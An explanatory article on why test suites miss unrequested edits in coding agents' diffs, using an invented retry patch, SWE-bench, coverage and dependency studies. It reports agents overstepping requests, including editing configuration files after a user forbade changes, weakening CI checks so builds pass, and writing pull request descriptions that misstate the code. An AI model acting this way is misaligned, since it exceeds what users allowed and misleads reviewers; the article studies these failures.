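# Unrequested code changes that test suites cannot see

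## What a test run checks and what it leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software project, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. It starts with a request, which is an issue, ticket or prompt describing what to change, and produces a diff (or patch), the full set of lines and files that differ before and after. The usual way to check a diff is to run tests, short programs that call part of the software with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A diff can pass every test and still contain unrequested edits, which are changes that are neither part of the request nor needed to fulfill it.

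A project's regression suite is the set of tests it runs to check that existing behaviour still works. For any one request, fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must continue to pass. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) based the benchmark in *SWE-bench* on this division, using 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects and the human fix for each. They ran the developer's new tests before and after each fix and kept only issues where at least one test went from failing to passing. A median of 51 further tests per issue check that existing functions still work. An agent's diff counts as a solution if it applies cleanly and passes all of these tests, and nothing else about it affects the score.

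The choice of tests to run matters too. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened, runs only the tests in test files that the developer changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took three tools' patches that had passed this check and ran all the developers' tests on them. On average, 7.8% turned out to be incorrect. The benchmark missed these mistakes only because it ran part of the suite, and edits that pass the whole suite are harder to catch.

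### The retry patch

Take an invented example, the retry patch. A project maintains an HTTP client, a library that other programs use to fetch web addresses. The request is for the client to retry once when a server answers 503, the code for a service that is temporarily unavailable. The agent writes the retry loop. Its diff also contains six other edits:

- a new file of notes about the design;
- a default timeout of 10 seconds where it used to be 30, although every test sets its own timeout;
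- a retry library in the project's dependency list, which the code does not need and never loads;
- an internal helper function, now exported as part of the public interface;
- a log line that prints the full URL of each request, including any access token in it;
- a rewritten branch for connections through a proxy, which no test enters.

The project has one fail-to-pass test, in which a fake server returns 503 and then 200 (success), and 40 pass-to-pass tests for everything the client did before. All 41 tests pass.

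The benchmark counts this task as solved. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, would call the diff plausible, which means only that it passes a particular test suite. To be correct, the program must do everything it should, and a finite suite checks only part of that. Some of the six edits may be welcome, but a user with a slow server now gets errors after ten seconds, and the log files contain access tokens.

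### When a test detects a change

Bugs slip past tests in much the same way, and researchers on software testing worked out the conditions long before coding agents existed. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, trace the idea to work by Morell and by Offutt and colleagues, who described how a fault leads to a failure in three stages: reach, infect and propagate. Voas described the same three under other names. The fourth stage, reveal, came later. Du and colleagues credit it to Li and Offutt, who studied how tests should check their results in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017), while *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) credits Ammann and Offutt. The initials give the model its name, RIPR. Applied to an edit, it sets four conditions for detection:

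1. Reach: a test must run the changed code.
2. Infect: the change must alter the program's state, the values it holds while running.
3. Propagate: the alteration must reach an output or the program's final state.
4. Reveal: an assertion, the line in a test that compares a result with the expected one, must check that output.

The original model covers faults and incorrect states. An unrequested edit is not necessarily wrong, so here an "altered state" means a state that differs from what it would have been without the edit.

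The retry loop meets all four conditions. The fake server's 503 makes the loop run, and the client then holds a second response instead of the first. The client returns that response to its caller, and the test asserts that the status is 200, so the test fails without the loop.

Du and colleagues give an example that fails at the last step, where the test checks the result. A subscription account has a flag for active membership and a wallet holding 10 units of money. Charging one month empties the wallet and sets the flag to true. They change one comparison from "less than zero" to "less than or equal to zero", so that an empty wallet now cancels the membership. The test runs the changed line, the flag becomes false, and it is still false when control returns to the test. But the test asserts only that the charge succeeded and that the wallet holds zero, so it passes.

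Du and colleagues used mutation testing, which plants small artificial bugs to see how many the tests catch. They planted more than 40,000 bugs in ten open-source projects and followed them through 1.1 million test runs. Infection rates, which measure how often a bug altered the program's state, ranged from 64.3% to 94.1%. Once a bug had altered the state, the alteration lasted to the end of the run in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases. Noticeably fewer runs then ended in a failed test, which suggests that tests often miss bugs at this last step. However, *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) cites a study by Lin and colleagues which concluded that tests miss planted bugs mainly because the infection fails to propagate. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Du and colleagues count any altered state that the test code could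 still have inspected as propagation. Both results concern bugs planted one at a time in existing code, whereas an agent's diff also contains files and settings that are not code.

The four conditions can be compressed into one formula. Let *S* be the project after the agent's work, *S* ⊖ *u* the same project with edit *u* reverted, and *V*(*t*, *S*) the verdict, pass or fail, of test *t* on *S*. For a suite *T*:

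*u* is invisible to *T* if and only if *V*(*t*, *S*) = *V*(*t*, *S* ⊖ *u*) for every *t* in *T*.

The tests detect only one of the seven edits. Reverting the retry loop changes one test's verdict, but all 41 tests still pass after any one of the other six edits is reverted.

A pass or fail result gives very little information about a program. *Partitioning Patches into Test-equivalence Classes for Scaling Program Repair* (Mechtaev, Tan and colleagues, 2017) defines two programs as test-equivalent for a test if they give indistinguishable results on it, so that both pass or both fail. The repair system in the paper could rewrite one faulty condition in Libtiff, a library for image files, in 56,243 ways. On the test that exposed the bug, these versions fell into just five groups, and within each group the condition took the same sequence of values throughout the run.

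Older work on regression testing has nearly the same formula, but without a separate "reveal" condition. Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, call a test modification-revealing when the old program *P* and the new program *P*′ give different outputs on it, *P*(*t*) ≠ *P*′(*t*). A test is modification-traversing when it runs new or modified code, or ran code that has since been deleted. If everything else stays constant between the two runs, only a traversing test can be a revealing one, which is the reach condition again. Programs that depend on the time of day or on chance can break that assumption. The "reveal" condition is unnecessary here because Rothermel and Harrold (1997), in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, define a test to include the complete specified output for its input, so any change in output is a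 failed test. But actual assertions check only a few values, so two versions can produce different outputs and get identical verdicts.

The formula also applies to only one edit at a time. Suppose an agent adds the same safety check in two places. Each copy is invisible because the other still performs the check when that copy is reverted, but reverting both makes a test fail.

### Three ways to stay invisible

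Defining a difference between two runs helps in sorting the six edits. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) runs the same test on the program before and after a change. It records a behavioural difference if only one run ends in an error, if both end in errors of different types, or if neither ends in an error but the outputs differ. It removes incidental details such as timestamps and discards any test that gives different results when repeated.

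| Edit in the retry patch | When does a run of the client differ? | Why all 41 tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Never | Inert: no run can show it |
| Unused retry library | Never, if the rest of the installation stays the same | Inert: no run can show it |
| Shorter default timeout | When a caller sets no timeout and the server is slow | Unexercised: every test sets a timeout |
| Rewritten proxy branch | When the connection goes through a proxy | Unexercised: no test uses a proxy |
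| Exported helper | Whenever a program loads the client | Unchecked: no test lists the public names |
| Full URLs in the log | On every request | Unchecked: no test reads the log |

An inert edit never changes how the program runs. The client never opens the notes file or loads the retry library, so no test input can exercise either one. Repeated runs cannot prove that an edit is inert, because the next input might produce a different result. Proving it requires reasoning about the code, for example by showing that no line imports the library.

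An unexercised edit changes how the program runs, but only under inputs and settings that the tests don't use. One extra test that connects through a proxy would run the rewritten branch. If the client is in Python, the line that changes the default timeout from 30 to 10 does run during the tests, because Python evaluates default values when it defines a function. But no test makes a call that uses the default.

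An unchecked edit changes what the code does during the tests, but no assertion checks that change. Each of the 41 tests that sends a request, for example, writes a full URL to the log. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks for agents, has a starker example. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for a function that processes incoming mail. Every message in the test had already been seen, and the test asserted that the result was 0, that a certain call was never made and that there were two messages. The benchmark then replaced the entire function body with "return 0", and the test still passed because all three assertions hold for a function that does nothing.

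Coverage, the share of code that runs during the tests, reveals only some of these edits. *Change And Cover* (2026) defines patch coverage as the share of changed executable lines that existing tests run. Suppose the retry patch changes 30 executable lines and the tests run all but the 12 in the proxy branch. Its patch coverage is then 18/30, or 60%, and a reviewer can trace the shortfall to the proxy code. The log line and the timeout count as covered, but Wu and colleagues point out that a test can execute a changed statement without checking the behaviour it affects. The notes file and the entry in the dependency list are not executable code, so patch coverage excludes them.

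### Whether anyone asked for it

Better inputs or stricter assertions may help a test run detect an edit, but they do not show whether the user requested it.

Suppose two users have identical copies of the HTTP client. One asks for a retry on 503, and the other asks for the same retry plus a default timeout of 10 seconds. Both receive the same patch, which adds the retry and the timeout. The two patched programs behave identically under the same conditions, so every test gives the same result on both, even though only the second user requested the timeout. Tests can't detect this difference because it depends on how the diff compares with the request, and the program's output doesn't contain the request.

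A test can check part of the request, as the fail-to-pass test does, but only because someone read the request and wrote an assertion for that part. Such a test usually specifies what should happen. It is harder to write assertions that rule out changes to things the request doesn't mention, such as timeouts, proxies and logs.

The only things tests strictly cannot observe are an edit that changes no execution and the fact that nobody asked for an edit. A new test could catch an unexercised or unchecked edit. A test could even catch the notes file by listing the project's files instead of running the client. Wang and colleagues found developer tests of this kind that look for trailing whitespace in the source.

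Two words keep these questions apart. An unneeded edit is one that can go without any chosen test failing. An unrequested edit is one that the request neither asks for nor requires. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measure the first. They split each successful patch into blocks of changed lines, revert one block, rerun the task's tests and call the block needed if the tests now reject the patch:

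*n*(*u*) = 1 − *O*(*S* ⊖ *u*)

Here *O* is the oracle, which is whatever decides if a program is acceptable. In this case it is the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests together, and it returns 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Because the complete patch passes, *n*(*u*) = 0 means the same as "invisible" in the formula above. In the worked example, a date parser should return nothing for an empty string. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a debugging log line and a renamed variable. Only the fix is needed, so the patch scores 1/4.

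Code that the tests do not need may still have been requested. Goel and colleagues found that human developers' patches for the same benchmark also contain such code, making up 434 of 1,317 blocks (33%), and few people would conclude that a third of what those developers wrote was uncalled for. For the agents' patches, they had a language model write small scripts to compare behaviour with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 blocks they could examine, 88.5% changed behaviour on at least one script. In 35.5% of cases, the developer's own patch behaved like the agent's patch with the block left in, most likely because the issue called for that behaviour and the tests did not cover it. In another 44.6%, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block.

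Goel and colleagues label that last group unrequested changes. This is a reasonable estimate, but it treats the developer's patch as if it were the request, and developers make choices of their own. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct. The text of 45 of them differed from the developer's version, in some cases because they changed a different place in the code.

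Tests can also make an unrequested change look necessary. Suppose the agent had renamed an internal function throughout the client without being asked. Restoring the old name only in the definition would break the program, and so would restoring it in any single call that a test runs. Each of those blocks would then count as needed.

Any method that targets unrequested edits therefore needs a statement of what the user wanted. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote the tasks themselves, so they can score unrequested files and changes to unrelated files separately from whether the agent did the job. Testora, a tool that Hu and colleagues combine with their own, finds behavioural differences and compares them with the description of the pull request, the form in which a developer submits a diff for review. The description reflects the intention of whoever wrote it. If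 the agent wrote it and listed the shorter timeout there, the timeout matches the description even though the user never asked for it.

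## New files, dead code and untested branches

Test suites easily miss new files. A program runs a file only when something loads it, usually an import statement in another file, and nothing in the retry patch imports the design notes. For the same reason, tests miss a script that an agent wrote to reproduce a bug and then left in the project.

### Files that tools load automatically

The exceptions are files that tools find by name or location, which can change behaviour even though no line of code mentions them. pytest, a common test runner for Python, loads any file called conftest.py in the folders where it looks for tests. Such a file can replace the network connection for every test in its folder, or skip some of the tests. Many applications also load whatever they find in a plugins folder.

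Database migrations are another exception. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by shortening a text column. Django, a Python web framework, keeps migrations in a set folder, and one command runs every migration not yet applied to a database. By default, Django's test runner runs them too, but on a new, empty database. Suppose an agent adds a migration that cuts a column from 200 characters to 50. The tests pass because their sample text is short. On the real database, the migration may fail or cut off customers' text.

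A stray file can also be loaded in place of another. Python searches the running script's folder before its standard library, so it can load a scratch file called random.py from that folder instead of the standard random module.

New files can interfere with grading. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a setup for SWE-bench in which agents can write files anywhere in the project. The graders' tests are added only after the agent has finished, and a file the agent created might already be at the path of one of them. The setup therefore deletes any file at such a path and restores any existing test file that the graders' patch changes. This cleanup would not remove a new conftest.py at some other path.

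Scratch scripts seem to be rare in finished patches. Goel and colleagues traced each block in 6,728 successful patches to the step that wrote it. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, only 154, in 55 patches, came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a guess. However, the patches were for benchmark tasks, and the count excludes non-code files such as Markdown summaries.

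Data on how often real pull requests include stray summary files is hard to find. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans and found that the agents' pull requests changed fewer files, a medium-sized difference. That counts against the idea that agents add stray files everywhere, but the comparison covers all changed files, wanted or not.

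### Dead code and untested branches

Dead code cannot run. Examples are a function that nothing calls, a line after an unconditional return, and a check for a condition that earlier code has ruled out. An untested branch, such as the rewritten proxy code in the retry patch, can run, but only on inputs that the tests don't include.

A coverage report shows both dead code and untested branches as lines that did not run. To tell them apart, someone has to work out whether any input could reach the code. Searching for calls to the function helps, but it may miss some, because a Python program can build a function's name as text and call it that way.

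Trying more inputs can also show that code is not dead. The comparison scripts that Goel and colleagues ran showed no difference for 11.5% of unneeded blocks, which were guards that had no effect and checks that repeated other checks. The result depends partly on which model writes the scripts. On 388 blocks that two models both examined, GPT-6.1 Sol's scripts showed a change in behaviour for 89% and Claude Opus 5.5's for 81%. Some blocks that showed no change in one model's scripts evidently did something, so 11.5% is best read as an upper limit on the share of unneeded blocks that are dead code.

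A line that sets an unused variable is not always dead code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counts 28,272 unused variables or parameters and 24,357 unused arguments in commits written with AI assistants. If a line stores the result of a web request in a variable that nothing reads, the program still sends the request.

An addition that looks harmless can also disable existing code. When a Python file defines two functions with the same name, the second replaces the first. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) found this mistake in a benchmark's tests. One test was meant to call the edited function with sample data, but a second test with the same name replaced it, leaving only a check that the function existed.

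### Coverage in two editing benchmarks

That benchmark was EDIT-Bench, one of two that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur audited. In both, a model edits existing code according to a human-written instruction. Experienced programmers wrote the 105 Python problems in CanItEdit, while the 108 core problems in EDIT-Bench come from requests that developers typed into a code editor.

The audit ran each problem's tests on a passing solution and recorded which lines were executed. Whole-file coverage counts all statements in the file, while changed-region coverage, like patch coverage, counts only the edited lines. CanItEdit supplies reference solutions. EDIT-Bench does not, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur generated solutions with models that had already passed all the tests, and got 91 to run.

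| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions measured | 105 of 105 | 91 of 108 |
| Tests per problem (median) | 13 | 4 |
| Whole-file coverage | Median 100%, mean 99.8% | Median 40.0%, mean 48.7% |
| Changed-region coverage | No separate figure, since whole files were almost fully covered | Median 85.7%, mean 64.9% |

In a typical EDIT-Bench problem, the tests run most of the edited lines but less than half of the file. An extra edit elsewhere in the file could easily fall on lines that no test runs. Mean coverage of the edited lines is far below the median, partly because the tests in 11 problems run none of those lines.

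In 39 of the 91 problems, changed-region coverage was below 75%. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur had a language model examine these, and it attributed the low coverage in 35 of them to deliberate choices, such as tests that inspect the source text instead of running it. They confirmed by hand that the tests for the other four were inadequate. In one, the edit adds a requested boundary check for moving squares, but the test makes only simple moves that never reach the boundary, so that branch goes untested.

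In the model's assessment, 59% of these 39 suites would also miss changes outside the requested edit. That figure applies only to the suites with low coverage, and nobody planted extra edits to check it. In one case, the tests for a neural network count its dropout layers, so a solution that adds the right layers but also changes the sizes of the convolution kernels still passes.

CanItEdit's near-complete coverage is clearly better, but it was measured on the reference solutions. A model's solution may contain a branch that the reference lacks and the tests never enter. CanItEdit measures this separately with ExcessCode, which reports changed lines that no test runs.

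### Pseudo-tested methods

In 2016 Niedermayr and colleagues described pseudo-tested methods, an extreme case of code that tests run but do not check. A method is a function that belongs to a class, and it is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass when someone deletes its entire body. The mail-processing function in *SWE Atlas* has the same weakness, since the tests would still pass if "return 0" replaced it.

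Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the study on 21 Java projects. Their tool empties one method at a time and runs the tests. If the method has to return a value, the tool makes it return fixed values in turn, such as true and then false, or 0 and then 1. A method counts as pseudo-tested only if the tests pass every time. The tool skips trivial methods, such as those that only return a stored value.

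Of 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, with rates ranging from 1% to 46% between projects. Vera-Pérez and colleagues report that the original study found 6% to 53% and attribute the difference to their choice of methods and replacement values. The highest rate was in SCIFIO, a library for scientific images. There, 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods belong to one class that writes metadata into medical images, and no test checks that metadata.

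Tests can miss a change for reasons that are easy to overlook. One test in Apache Commons IO, a Java library for reading and writing data, sends data through a stream that copies it to two others, then asserts that the two copies match. The test still passes if the writing method is emptied, because both copies are then empty. A test in another library, Commons Codec, computed a series of results but had no assertions. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added one, they found that one of the test's inputs was wrong.

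A coverage report marks edits inside such a method as run, and the tests can catch some of them. For example, one pseudo-tested method throws an error if it receives fewer than two inputs. Six tests run it, always with more than two, so deleting the check doesn't change their results. But forcing the check to be true makes the method throw an error on valid input, and the tests fail. The method also has an untested branch, because the tests never run the line that throws the error.

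Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the extra work of writing better tests.

### Duplicate helpers

A duplicate helper is a new function that does the same thing as an existing one. It differs from the edits above because the new code calls it and the tests may check its results thoroughly. Reverting it makes a test fail, so it appears necessary, even though the agent could have called the existing function. The tests cannot reveal the duplication because both functions return the right answer.

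Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. They converted each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and for each pull request found the greatest similarity between any new function and any existing one. This averaged 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for humans'. The gap is large, but it comes from one project, and similarity scores don't measure the share of pull requests that contain a real duplicate.

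Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, measured how often agents duplicated code, though in a benchmark. Each of their 75 tasks is a chain of about five requests on the same codebase. They counted a function as duplicated if the agent's code called at least 80% of the functions that it calls, but not the function itself. The share of chains containing a duplicate rose from 13.8% after the first request to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

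That rise is consistent with agents adding duplicates at a steady rate, so it does not by itself show that they got worse as the work went on. A chain stays in the count once it contains a duplicate, and a constant 13.8% chance at each request would give about 52% by the fifth. The figures may also overstate the problem in ordinary work, because Ma and colleagues designed every task so that a good solution would reuse existing code.

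### What these edits cost later

The first problem is review time, since a reviewer has to read an extra edit to learn that it does nothing. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li et al., 2025) classified samples of merged pull requests and found that 39.9% of those made with Claude Code had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of human ones. The most common combination was a new feature with tests, which many reviewers would want. Projects still rejected some agents' pull requests because of their size.

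Code review has slowed as agents have spread, but it is unclear how much unrequested edits contribute. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells developer analytics. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, median time in review rose by 441.5%, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. The number of pull requests alone could explain much of that.

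Duplicates are harder for a reviewer to spot, because the reviewer has to know what else the project contains. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code or files outside the change. Such comments were more common in larger projects, on both agents' and humans' pull requests. If the reviewer misses a duplicate, someone may later fix a bug in one copy and leave it in the other.

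Errors in extra documentation are harder to notice. Suppose the notes file in the retry patch states that the client retries once, and a year later a developer raises the limit to three. No test fails, and the next person or agent to read the notes gets the wrong number. Pull request descriptions can be wrong from the start. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), 1.7% of agents' pull requests had descriptions that seriously mismatched the code, and these took 3.5 times as long to merge. The mismatch may not have caused the whole delay, since complicated changes are harder to describe and slower to review.

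Dead code does little harm until somebody uses it. If the agent had also left an unused helper that retries any failed request, including payment requests, a developer might later find it and use it, assuming it works because it has been in the project for a year. The first time a payment went through but the reply got lost, the helper would charge the customer again.

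## Changed configuration defaults and added dependencies

Unlike dead code, a changed default immediately affects every caller that doesn't set its own value. Tests usually set their own values and often run with their own set of installed packages, so they can miss both the shorter timeout and the extra library in the retry patch.

### A timeout that no test waits for

The retry patch cuts the client's default timeout from 30 seconds to 10. Suppose one of the 40 pass-to-pass tests checks that the client gives up on a server that never answers. Waiting out the real default would add half a minute to every test run, so the test's author chose a much shorter timeout:

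1. The test calls the client with a timeout of 0.1 seconds.
2. Because the caller supplied a value, the client ignores its default.
3. The fake server stays silent, and after 0.1 seconds the client raises a timeout error.
4. The test asserts that a timeout error occurred, and passes.

The default plays no part in these steps, so the test passes whether it is 30, 10 or 1.

Suppose a user's program sets no timeout and fetches a report that takes the server 15 seconds to produce. The request succeeded under the old default of 30 seconds, but under the new default the client times out after 10 seconds and raises an error. Requests that finish within 10 seconds still succeed, and those that need more than 30 still fail, only sooner, so the new errors all come from requests that take between 10 and 30 seconds. If 2 requests in every 1,000 fall in that range and the program sends 500,000 a day,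 it gets 1,000 new errors a day.

The shorter timeout also breaks part of the feature the user asked for. An overloaded server may take 15 seconds to return a 503. With a 30-second timeout, the client receives the 503 and retries, but a 10-second timeout ends the request before the 503 arrives, so the client never retries. The fail-to-pass test doesn't reveal this because its fake server responds immediately.

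### When a settings file hides the default

A test can fail to detect the edit even if its code doesn't refer to a timeout. Suppose the client reads its timeout from settings files. At startup it loads a file of defaults, then a file for the current environment, whose values replace the defaults. The settings file for tests sets the timeout to 2 seconds so that a stuck test ends quickly. The one for production contains a server address but no timeout, so production uses the default.

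| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults file | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Test settings file | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Production settings file | Not set | Not set |
| Timeout during tests | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Timeout in production | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

If the agent had edited the production file instead, the tests would not have loaded it. Some projects run a few tests under production settings for this reason.

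Clear instructions don't always prevent such edits. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent changed core configuration files after a user told it not to modify any existing code, and the system then failed to boot. People notice a boot failure quickly, but a timeout that is too short causes scattered errors that look like the effects of a slow network.

### What studies of configuration changes count

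Several studies look at agents' changes to CI/CD files, which control the automation that builds, tests and releases a project. Most of these files use YAML, a text format for settings. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) covers 8,031 pull requests in which five agents changed YAML files. Of 711,923 file changes, 23,161 (3.25%) were to YAML files, including 7,817 (about 1.1%) to CI/CD files. The abstract gives 3.25% as the CI/CD share, but that is the share for all YAML files. Of the CI/CD changes, 96.77% were for GitHub Actions, GitHub's own automation service.

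Builds succeeded about as often for pull requests that changed GitHub Actions files (75.59%) as for the rest (74.87%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. But a CI/CD file determines which tests run. If an agent removes an old Python version from the list of versions to test, or marks a failing step as optional, the build may succeed only because it checks less. In the formula for invisibility, such an edit changes the suite *T* as well as the project *S*. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this problem circular verification in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*.

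One study examined 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025. Between 4.48% and 4.55% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files (including CI/CD files, container definitions and cloud settings). Of these mixed pull requests, 43.1% to 56.2% merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. The person who started the agent may still have read the diff, which would leave no record. The data is old for this field, and one of the two datasets had lost file information for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests.

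Reviewers who do check configuration changes may have a lot to read. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, found that agents' pull requests to files defining cloud resources, networks and access rights were about four times larger than humans'. A changed setting is easier to overlook in a larger diff, but size alone doesn't show that any of the changes were unrequested.

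None of these studies measures changed defaults in application code, and there seems to be no published count of them for agents. The categories that Goel and colleagues use don't separate them, because a default in a JSON, YAML or TOML file counts as configuration and one in a Python file counts as code. On SWE-bench Verified, tests made up 61% of extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. These add up to 100%, so extra edits to configuration files must have been rare, but an unknown part of the 21% may be changed defaults. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched agents' pull requests for 17 kinds of change that can break other people's code, but give no separate figure for defaults.

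*An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) found 56 commits in which human developers changed 81 default values, in systems such as the database HBase. For 10 of the 32 numeric settings whose new values it traced, developers had adjusted the old default to fix a failure in production, which suggests that testing had not exposed the problem. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) found 203 cases in JavaScript projects where developers changed what happens when a caller leaves a value out. These counts are not rates, so they can't be compared with figures for agents, but they show that developers change defaults on purpose. A changed default in an agent's diff is therefore not automatically a mistake.

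### Manifests, lockfiles and transitive dependencies

A project can also pick up a changed default by upgrading a dependency. In version 0.22 of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the default for a parameter called gamma changed from "auto" to "scale". *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) gives an example of a program that relied on the old default. Its accuracy changed by 77 percentage points between versions, with nothing to alert its developers. A change like this may appear in the project's diff only as a new version number for the library.

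That number is usually in a manifest, the file where a project lists the packages it needs directly. JavaScript projects use package.json, and many Python projects use requirements.txt. A package manager reads the manifest and downloads the packages from a registry, a public collection such as npm or PyPI. Those packages may need other packages, called transitive dependencies, which the manifest doesn't list.

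A manifest entry can name one exact version or allow a range, so two people who install from the same manifest in different months may get different code. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies. It can also hold a project on an old release that a newer manifest would not require, as Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) point out in *YUL*.

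The retry patch adds one line to the manifest. If the retry library needs two other packages, and one of those needs a third, the next installation brings in four packages. The client loads none of them, so the edit doesn't affect the client as long as the rest of the installation stays the same. But if the retry library works only with an old version of a package the client uses, the package manager may install the old version for both, and the client then runs differently because of a library it never loads. Some packages also run scripts during installation, so a malicious one can do harm before any program imports it.

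### When tests catch an added package

Whether tests detect a new dependency depends mainly on how the test environment installs its packages. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use a frozen environment, with packages installed before the agent writes its diff. Many projects instead install packages from the changed manifest each time the tests run.

| What the diff does | Frozen environment | Installed from the changed manifest |
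|---|---|---|
| Lists a new package but never loads it | Tests pass | Tests pass if the installation succeeds and other versions stay the same |
| Lists a new package and imports it | Tests that load the code fail because the package is missing | The package is present, so tests can pass |
| Lists and imports a package that is already installed | Tests can pass | Tests can pass |
| Imports a missing package without listing it | Tests that load the code fail | Tests that load the code fail |
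| Raises the version of an existing package | Tests still use the old version | Tests use the new version, and fail only if they check something that changed |

If the client had imported the retry library, the import would have failed in a frozen environment, and so would every test that loads the client. Those tests would have failed whether or not the user wanted the library.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and import a package in application code without listing it in the manifest. If the package is installed only because a testing tool needs it, the tests pass in both kinds of environment. Production has no testing tools, so the program crashes there when it tries to load the package.

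Prebuilt environments can also make a needed manifest entry look like an unneeded edit. Goel and colleagues graded every edit in the benchmarks' official, prebuilt environments. Reverting a manifest line there doesn't uninstall the package, so the tests will normally pass without the line, even if a fresh installation would fail.

### How often agents add dependencies

Two studies seem to disagree about how often agents add dependencies. Both use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, restricted to projects with at least about 100 stars. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) found that only 345 of 26,760 pull requests (1.3%) added a dependency. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in agents' pull requests, of which 45%, or about 24,000,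 were additions.

| | Twist and Zhang | Singla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests | 26,760 | 33,596 |
| Scope | Four languages | Seven package ecosystems |
| Main measure | Share of pull requests that add a dependency | Number of individual changes to manifests |
| Dependencies added | 2,128 | About 24,000 |
| Additions per pull request | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The studies' results differ partly because the studies count different things. One pull request can add many dependencies, and the 345 pull requests that Twist and Zhang found added about six each. They attribute much of the variety in the packages to a few pull requests that set up entire new projects, where most of the new packages are probably part of the task.

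That explanation is not enough, though. The two results still differ by a factor of nine when both are measured as additions per pull request. If only 1.3% of the pull requests in the larger sample added dependencies, each would have had to add about 55.

Singla and colleagues covered more ecosystems, which accounts for some of the gap. Each team also wrote its own text-matching rules to recognise new manifest entries, and the rules may treat moved entries or projects with several manifests differently. Twist and Zhang's TypeScript result, which also covers JavaScript, looks especially low. Of 7,480 pull requests, 2,847 imported an external library but only nine added a dependency, in an ecosystem known for its many small packages. Twist and Zhang checked 100 diffs per language by hand, but if additions are rare, a sample of that size could easily contain none of the additions their rules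 missed.

The 1.3% is therefore best read as a low estimate, but it fits with another of their results, that 29.5% of pull requests import some library. Agents seem to work mostly with packages that a project already has. When they add one, it is often a testing or development tool.

Neither study compares the additions with what the user requested. A pull request for a new chart may need a chart library, while the retry patch doesn't need the retry library it adds, but each would count as one addition.

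### Vulnerable and outdated versions

An agent that adds or updates a package has to pick a version, and the request rarely specifies one. Singla and colleagues checked each chosen version against the security flaws public when the pull request was opened. Agents chose a version with a known flaw in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%), and humans did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). A fixed version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

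Tests seldom catch a security flaw in an added package, because the flaw usually shows only when someone sends hostile input. A known flaw doesn't prove that a project is at risk, since the project may never use the affected part of the package.

The flawed versions that agents chose were harder to replace than those humans chose. The nearest fix was in a new major version, which may require changes to the project's own code, in 36.8% of cases for agents and 12.9% for humans.

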